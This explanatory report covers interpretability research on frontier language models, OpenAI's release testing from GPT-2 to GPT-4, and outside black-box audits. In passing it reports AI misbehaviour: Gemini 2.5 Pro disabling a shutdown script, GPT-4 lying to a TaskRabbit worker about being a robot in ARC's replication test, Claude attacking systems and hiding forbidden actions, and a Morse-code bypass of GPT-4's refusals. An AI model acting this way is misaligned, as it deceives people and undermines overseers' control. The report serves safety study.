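| No features | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bridge 3, music 1, law 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
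| Bridge 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bridge 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The second description reconstructs the activations perfectly, but it has a higher loss than the simpler, correct one. The sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder to explain each input with a handful of features. It also causes an unwanted bias called shrinkage, which affects every feature. In the last row, slightly understating the strength of the bridge feature gives a lower loss than the true value. Gao and colleagues avoided shrinkage by removing the penalty and having the autoencoder keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

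An autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, or have another language model propose a name. These names can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high mark to the explanation that it responded to the word "stop", which is far too broad.

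### Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers made this method work on a transformer with a single layer. It was unclear whether it would work on a commercial model until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token (a word or part of a word).

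One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features corresponded to people, countries, errors in computer code, sycophancy and deception.

The team tested whether features affect behaviour by fixing some of them at artificial values and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but it wrote one when a scam-email feature was set to ten times its normal maximum. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet to forget a word. It replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. When they raised a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and wrote that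 it could not forget it.

These experiments provide causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot, but setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts it in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. They therefore show what a feature can do to the output but reveal less about what it does in a normal conversation. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

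They also made some progress from identifying features to explaining mechanisms. In one example, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels" with either "sad" or "happy". Two features contributed most to "sad": one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The researchers confirmed this by switching features off and measuring the change. But they had features from only one layer, so they could not trace how the model computed those features or how later layers used them.

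The dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest autoencoder. Common concepts usually had their own feature and rare ones often did not. The researchers estimated from this pattern that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of around a billion working features. The autoencoder may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining broader ones, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

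About 65 per cent of the largest autoencoder's 34 million features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features. If a model like Sonnet contains a billion features, as Amodei suspects, the share found is closer to one per cent than to three. But there may be no fixed total, because the number of features depends partly on how finely the researchers divide them. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific.

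The autoencoders reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations they were trained on. Templeton and colleagues thought their set of features was quite likely orders of magnitude short of complete, even for the one layer they had studied. Finding the features in every layer with existing methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet had taken, which they considered untenable.

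Just over two weeks later OpenAI published a similar dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million features from a point five-sixths of the way through the model. Better training left only 7 per cent of them inactive. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that many features were still hard to interpret, with no clear pattern in the texts that activated them.

Gao and colleagues measured how much the autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero is so destructive that almost any reconstruction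 scores well, so the 98.2 per cent does not mean that OpenAI had nearly finished explaining this part of GPT-4. OpenAI thought that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

### Tracing a path through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary lists concepts but does not show how one leads to another. In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) published a method called circuit tracing that connects them, and tried it on an 18-layer model. A companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The procedure has four steps:

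1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's MLPs. It reads the activations in each layer and uses features to predict what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will add. For Haiku, it had about 30 million features.
2. They run one prompt and record the active features. Wherever the imitation differs from the real model they add a correction, so that the two give the same output for that prompt.
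3. They calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens later features and the final answer. After removing the weak connections, they have a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model.

The team used this method to find the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" that Amodei uses as his example. To test it, they replaced the Texas features with California features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined a chain of reasoning with something closer to a memorised association.

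In another experiment, the researchers gave Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Haiku had evidently chosen the rhyme in advance and written the line to reach it, which is surprising in a system trained to predict one word at a time.

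These are level-two explanations, which cover more varied behaviour than the GPT-2 circuit does but are less thorough. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The researchers chose the prompts, which were mostly short, so the figure does not measure how much anyone understands of what Haiku does for its users. Even in a successful case, the graph captures only part of the computation. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words.

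One source of the gap is the corrections in step 2, which stand for computation that the features fail to capture. Another is attention, because the graphs take as given where each head attended and do not explain why. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph would leave out the most interesting part, how the model comes to attend to one name and not the other. Wang and colleagues spent most of their effort on that question.

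### Why the lag became shorter

The lags in the table shrank partly because researchers made progress. In 2022 they could trace one behaviour in a small model, and by 2025 they could trace parts of many behaviours in a commercial one.

Inventing a method takes much longer than reusing it. GPT-4 had been public for about half a year before Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders worked on a one-layer model, so an early dictionary of GPT-4's features was hardly possible. By the time Claude 3 Sonnet came out, the method existed, and its inventors worked for the company that had built the model and could inspect its internals before its release. Wang's team, by contrast, worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, and depended on a model that OpenAI had released.

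The accounts also differ in what they explain. The dictionaries for GPT-4 and Sonnet belong mostly to level one, with some evidence that the features affect the output. Sonnet's lag of 11 weeks is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-2's lag of 3 years and 9 months. GPT-2 small and Haiku can be compared more fairly, at level two, where the lag fell to five months for Haiku.

Outsiders gained less from this than the dates suggest. For safety and competitive reasons, Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size and left the units off some of its graphs. OpenAI published a viewer for the GPT-4 features but released full autoencoders only for GPT-2 small. Without the commercial models' parameters, other researchers could read about those models but could not repeat the experiments.

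The level-three lag is still growing for all four models. For GPT-2 small, it had reached almost eight years by December 2026. Larger models may be harder to cover. Gao and colleagues found that within the GPT-4 family, a bigger model needed a bigger autoencoder to achieve the same error. A laboratory could therefore explain a smaller share of each new model, even if it published its first account sooner after release each time.

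### Two laboratories change their aims

For several years, the main goal was to explain the models completely. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's research as laying a foundation, with superposition as the first problem to solve. By the end of 2026, research teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had set this goal aside for nearer-term ones.

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with a more direct bearing on safety. An important reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. The team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but it generally did not. Attempts to use features to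 remove knowledge from a model also went badly. Another group's work on detecting personal information was a partial exception, as the autoencoders did better overall but worse on English-only data.

The team also blamed its own methods. It had judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, and had improved that score without knowing how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. Nanda and colleagues still rate autoencoders highly for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has learned facts about a particular person. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends collecting examples of it and using a simpler method.

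They also see obstacles to any complete explanation. Larger dictionaries keep picking up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. Backup mechanisms like GPT-2's make it harder to interpret experiments that switch parts off. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so there is much more computation to explain than in a single prediction.

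The new approach is to choose a concrete task on a current model, try the simplest methods first and count success on the task as evidence of progress. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time, so they did not need to examine its activations. In reply to the objection that this approach amounts to giving up, the team answered "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes", but denied that safety requires near-complete reverse-engineering. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda about his work, Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field's goal "probably dead".

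Anthropic described its own change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December. Lindsey writes that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what models compute at other levels of detail.

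Lindsey's reasons differ in emphasis from DeepMind's. One is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in the real world, for instance by attacking other people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its internals may contain evidence. Another is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to its behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the written reasoning was enough to find the answer in the Gemini case, but if later models write down less of what matters, this easier method will fail more often and researchers will have to examine the activations.

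Both teams still study model internals, and Anthropic still works on its older tools. In June 2026 it published preliminary work on a new kind of sparse autoencoder, and it has also developed natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text. The change may bring faster answers to specific questions about a new model, but it also means that two of the laboratories with the best access to frontier models are no longer working mainly towards level three.

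### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) appeared four days after DeepMind's announcement and argued against abandoning the fuller aim. It cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model, including new work on circuit sparsity. Its main argument is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. This would matter most when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour. For example, a trustworthy model and one that behaves well because it has noticed a test may give identical answers, so success on a task could leave researchers unable to tell them apart.

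Others object to judging research by its short-term usefulness. A reader replying to Nanda and colleagues argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly argues that if interpretability has to compete on tasks with methods that ignore the internals, the surviving projects will be those that perform best on the task, whether or not they produce any understanding. For example, natural language autoencoders are useful to investigators, but their text can describe reasoning that never took place, and it is hard to trace which part of an activation led to which statement.

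DeepMind's team agrees that curiosity-driven research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue with it, but believes that too many researchers already prefer such work. It would also judge the ambitious projects by their practical results. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether success on simple models will carry over to frontier models. DeepMind's team acknowledges some progress on models designed to be interpretable from the start, but sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, by contrast, predicts that researchers can make frontier systems understandable before companies widely deploy superintelligent ones. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in being right. Its argument rests on the meaningful structure that researchers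 keep finding inside models. DeepMind's team does not dispute that this structure exists, but suspects that models also rely on a long tail of messier rules, on which the field has made little progress.

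## What did OpenAI check before releasing GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-4 well before the first substantial accounts of their internals appeared, so it had to decide on other grounds whether its models were safe enough to release. Between 2019 and 2023 it tested what the models wrote and watched what people did with them. Its published results covered the models' outputs and users, not the mechanisms inside the models.

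### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications", including fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI instead released a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters, as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

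In a staged release like this, the developer makes a system available in steps and studies the risks between them. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted this approach in May, after first withholding the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that larger versions tend to write more coherently and could therefore do more harm, but experience with a smaller version can guide the decision about the next. This works best if the danger grows gradually with size. If the full model had a harmful ability that the smaller ones lacked, studying the smaller ones would not reveal it.

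The first reactions were mixed. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers were largely negative, claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but warned about hinting at dangers without giving evidence. Over the next nine months, OpenAI and four research institutions gathered some of the missing evidence.

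Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early study, a person picked out the better samples. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged these credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times, as OpenAI reported in August. The follow-up study removed the human editor. Each of the three larger versions wrote 300 stories, and 200 people per version rated how believable, accurate and clear a story was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10:

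| Version | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to release the full model, since the second-largest was already public. But the averages may understate the risk, because a propagandist can discard the bad stories and publish the good ones. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the second-largest. All the stories continued the opening of a single article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, so the scores are weak evidence about fake reviews or fraudulent emails.

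Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned it on four collections of texts (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist) and generated about 50 passages from each model, starting with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The passages mostly matched the ideology and vocabulary of their sources. This showed that such misuse was possible, but not how likely it was.

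OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Its best detector, built on the BERT variant RoBERTa, was right about 95 per cent of the time on a test set that was half human and half machine-written. Its flags would have been less reliable online, where people wrote most of the text in 2019. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts, and that the detector erred on 5 per cent of each kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human. OpenAI estimated that a usable system might need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. In this example, 99.9 per cent accuracy would reduce the human share of flagged posts to about one in eleven.

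The bias study came closest to making a claim about the model's internals. Solaiman's team described its tests as a way to find associations encoded in GPT-2's weights (its parameters), but it did not examine the weights. Instead, it gave the model an opening such as "The criminal", collected at least 100 continuations and sorted them by reading them. The criminal was usually a man. The team noted that some of the biases had not been obvious before this analysis and that there was no standard way to measure them.

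Finally, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they were writing the code to carry it out. The discussion had declined by May, and the participants seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman's team acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss state-backed groups, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

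When OpenAI released the full model, it cited the small gain in credibility and the lack of strong evidence of misuse. It had also seen many beneficial uses, such as tools that complete computer code. Withholding the model was becoming less useful because others were replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students later published a similar model. The decision was reasonable given that evidence, but OpenAI knew little about the most capable attackers and could not take the model back. The release also helped later research into how GPT-2 works, because it gave outside researchers the parameters they used to trace the model's circuits.

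### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private and sold access through an API. It gave three reasons in its June 2020 announcement: sales would help pay for its research, the models were too large for most companies to run, and it could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access. Only the last reason is about safety, and it follows directly from OpenAI's experience with GPT-2.

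OpenAI limited who could use GPT-3 and what they could build with it. It could not make the model one signal among many, as Google had done to limit BERT's influence, because GPT-3's text was the product. OpenAI opened the interface as a private beta for approved users. Before an application could go live, its developer had to pass a review that covered, among other things, who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. The company paid particular attention to how open-ended an application was, because a program that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt was easier to abuse than one with a narrow topic, short outputs and a person checking them.

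After approval, OpenAI monitored use and could cut off customers for uses such as spam, harassment or deception. These controls substituted for knowledge of the model, because OpenAI could stop a customer from sending spam without knowing why GPT-3 can write it convincingly.

OpenAI soon widened access to GPT-3. In September 2020, it licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). In November 2021, it dropped the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could start experimenting as soon as they signed up. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to "progress with safeguards", including a free content filter, models that followed instructions better and its reviews of applications.

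OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that over almost two years the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found customers promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then suggested that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts might be the greater danger.

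OpenAI was fairly open about its mistakes. It had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic material out of the training data as aggressively as it might have. Existing academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice, and its own studies of the model's social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". The count of hundreds is hard to interpret because the number of abusers OpenAI missed is unknown, and the company asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect.

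### ChatGPT and training on human preferences

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had fine-tuned the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences. OpenAI (2022) describes three steps:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
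2. The model produced several alternative replies to the same message, and trainers ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply.
3. The chatbot generated more replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

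The standard method for the second step gives each reply a score r and uses the same S-shaped curve that Google's engineers used for search signals:

probability that a trainer prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula predicts that a trainer will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the trainers' choices as well as possible.

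Preference training changes the model's parameters based only on judgements about its outputs, so nobody has to know what the parameters did before or what they do afterwards. The method also rewards whatever the trainers prefer, including their mistakes. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. It also wrote that false answers were hard to eliminate because this stage of training had no source of truth, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

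OpenAI nevertheless treated preference training as an important part of preparing the model for release. It credited the method with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" and added a filter for some types of unsafe content. The launch post gave no failure rates for either, but it listed known faults, including that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question.

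OpenAI described ChatGPT as a free "research preview" intended to collect feedback. Users could report bad replies and mistakes by the filter, and could enter a contest for up to $500 in credits. OpenAI especially hoped to learn about risks it did not yet know of. A notice to users, preserved on a page titled *ChatGPT*, warned that the system might produce false or offensive content and was "not intended to give advice".

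The preview soon grew far larger than a normal research study. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users after five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. GPT-3's early customers had needed approval for each application, but ChatGPT users could ask about anything, including medicine and law, without approval. The notice was a weak safeguard because people could easily take advice from a system that was not supposed to give it.

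### GPT-4 and its system card

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. This was OpenAI's first for a GPT model, and it covered far more than the earlier announcements. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, credits the GPT-4 release with setting a precedent for publishing test results, safety information and limitations together.

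OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare to red-team GPT-4, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. One chemist connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the chemist used this setup to find similar compounds for sale, then ordered one and received it at home. Someone could in principle start from a dangerous compound instead. Other testers found that GPT-4 could shorten research into unconventional weapons, but that its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes.

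The experts worked with early versions of the model and with versions that had some of the safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to train it further, so the released model differed from the versions they had tested and was safer in many of the areas they had covered. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before the release. It acknowledged that its choice of experts favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced the risks they looked for.

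The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC gave the model a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

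ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. According to the system card, a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

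The card and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compare the model's outputs with those of GPT-3.5:

| Test | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82 per cent less often |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29 per cent more often |
| Producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts | 0.73 per cent, down from 6.48 per cent |
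| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points higher |
| Avoiding false additions to a text supplied by the user | 29 percentage points higher |

These are large improvements, but the first two figures are relative and do not show how often GPT-4 still failed. If GPT-3.5 had responded to 40 per cent of the disallowed requests, for instance, an 82 per cent reduction would leave GPT-4 responding to about 7 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), a product page, describes the model as 40 per cent more likely to give factual responses. This could be the same result as the 19-point gain, since a rise from 48 to 67 per cent is a relative increase of about 40 per cent.

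OpenAI achieved some of these gains by using GPT-4 in its own training. After preference training alone, the model still refused some innocuous requests and answered some dangerous ones. OpenAI wrote detailed rules for acceptable replies and had a copy of GPT-4 classify each reply under them, for example as a polite refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. These classifications determined an extra reward during training. To make the model less likely to add false information to a text it was given, OpenAI also had GPT-4 list the errors in its own replies and rewrite them, then trained on comparisons between the original and rewritten versions.

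OpenAI also used GPT-4 as one of the judges when measuring such errors. If GPT-4 consistently overlooks a mistake, that mistake could remain after training and go undetected in the automatic test. Google faced a similar problem when it used raters' scores both to train and to test DeepRank. OpenAI had human evaluations too, which provide a partly independent check.

Preference training also made GPT-4's confidence a much poorer guide to whether its answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Before that training, answers that it gave a probability of 80 per cent, for example, were correct about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI could detect the change because it had the model's probabilities as well as its text, but the measurement did not show what had changed inside the model.

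OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's abilities remarkably well without such an explanation. It trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the model's error in predicting the next word, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the smaller models. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final error accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. A similar method predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. These predictions were an advance, but they came from trends across models. OpenAI could not use them to identify which prompts would get around GPT-4's refusals, and it acknowledges in the technical report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

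OpenAI disclosed much less about how it had built GPT-4. The technical report gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could read more about GPT-4's behaviour than about that of any earlier OpenAI model, but they had far less information to help them explain it than they had for GPT-2.

### Learning from users

The four releases have much in common, even though OpenAI changed the details each time:

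| Release | Early access | Main evidence | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small version for everyone, larger ones for research partners | Credibility, detection and bias studies; forum monitoring | All parameters public after nine months |
| GPT-3 | Approved customers | Reviews of applications; monitoring of use | No waiting list after 17 months |
| ChatGPT | Free public preview | Trainers' preferences; experience with earlier models | Open to the public from the start |
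| GPT-4 | Outside experts and ARC | Red-teaming; refusal and accuracy tests | Public launch seven months after training |

OpenAI generally limited access, tested outputs, watched how people used the model and then widened access. ChatGPT fits this pattern least well, because OpenAI watched its use mainly through the public preview. OpenAI repeated the sequence with GPT-4's image input. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023), Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, began working with this feature in March 2023, before its broad release.

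The case for releasing models this way is that users do things no laboratory foresees. OpenAI argued in 2022 that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. For example, it had studied disinformation for two years without expecting people to use GPT-3 for so much medical spam. According to a later addition to the GPT-4 system card, a software engineer named Shane Jones discovered that people could sometimes use Morse code to get an image that GPT-4 would have refused to request in plain English. Hiring many more testers might not have uncovered this.

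One obvious objection to relying on use to discover faults is that it makes users the subjects of an experiment. Somebody has to encounter each fault first, as users of Microsoft's Bing Chat did in 2023 and users of GPT-4o did in 2025. ChatGPT's users had at least seen a warning, but the people who received spam written with GPT-3 had not agreed to anything and may never have known that a model was involved. OpenAI could reply that small early releases limit the number of people affected, and that it could withdraw access if something went wrong. That reply is fairly strong for GPT-3's private beta but much weaker for ChatGPT, which reached millions of people before OpenAI had studied the first reports. Withdrawing access also works only if the developer keeps control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator,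 leaked 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access.

The company running the experiment also decides when to end it. OpenAI earned money from wider access, and competition gave it a reason to hurry. Before launching GPT-4, it asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, but OpenAI went ahead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. The report acknowledged that even this might not reveal every use of a model.

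Learning from use works best for harms that are common, visible and small enough to correct, such as spam. It works much less well for rare disasters, because the first one could already do too much damage. Autonomous replication is such a risk, so OpenAI had ARC test for it before the launch. But when OpenAI released GPT-4, it had only the results of preliminary tests on earlier versions.

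## What can outside tests and audits establish without looking inside?

OpenAI chose who tested GPT-4 before its release and which versions they received. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without the developer's help by sending it inputs and examining the outputs. These tests can prove that a fault exists and show which inputs trigger it. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has no faults, and the tests rarely reveal why a fault occurs.

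### Simple sentences that commercial products got wrong

Developers usually test a language model by measuring its accuracy on part of a dataset held back from training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that the held-back examples often share the biases of the training data, and that a single score hides where the model fails. It proposes an alternative, CheckList, which adapts the software engineering practice of checking what a program does without reading its code.

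A tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known right answer. "The food is not poor" should not count as a complaint.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant. Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not affect whether the tweet counts as positive.
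- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

Templates make it easy to produce many examples. With ten options for each of three gaps, a single template yields 1,000 sentences.

The researchers applied CheckList to sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. They tested products that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold through APIs, along with versions of BERT and RoBERTa that had scored 92.7 and 94.8 per cent on a standard benchmark of film reviews. The table gives the percentage of test cases each one failed.

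| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Replacing a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

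A failure rate of 100 per cent applies only to sentences built from one pattern, so it does not mean that a product misread most of its customers' text. But the tests isolate abilities that a benchmark mixes together. BERT correctly classified 91.5 per cent of the benchmark sentences containing a negation, presumably because many of them had other clues to the reviewer's opinion.

Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours with CheckList. The team already had an in-house benchmark for negation and had been through many rounds of fixing faults that customers reported. With about 20 new tests, it still found many unknown bugs without examining the model's internals.

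Passing a test is harder to interpret. All three commercial products correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this only ruled out unfairness blatant enough to fail such simple checks. A similar template exposed a bias in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. When a text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1 per cent of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2 per cent of the time.

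A test can miss rare faults even when the model gets a perfect score, just as Google's samples of search queries could. A model that fails 0.3 per cent of cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a thousand random ones. Passing also gives little evidence of how the model handles kinds of sentence that nobody tested.

### Security flaws in Copilot's code

The same approach works on models that generate text. In June 2021, GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing software, released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot used a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. OpenAI's report on these models examined only one type of insecure code and called for a larger study. By August, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) had published a larger study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*

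The researchers started from the non-profit MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and could test for 18 of them. One is SQL injection, in which a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so the visitor can add commands of their own. For each weakness, the researchers prepared three unfinished programs that were safe so far but might be completed unsafely by a careless programmer. They requested 25 completions of each program and discarded those that would not run. GitHub's own scanning tool checked most of the rest, and the researchers inspected the others by hand. One further experiment varied the wording around a single task, and another tried a language for designing computer chips.

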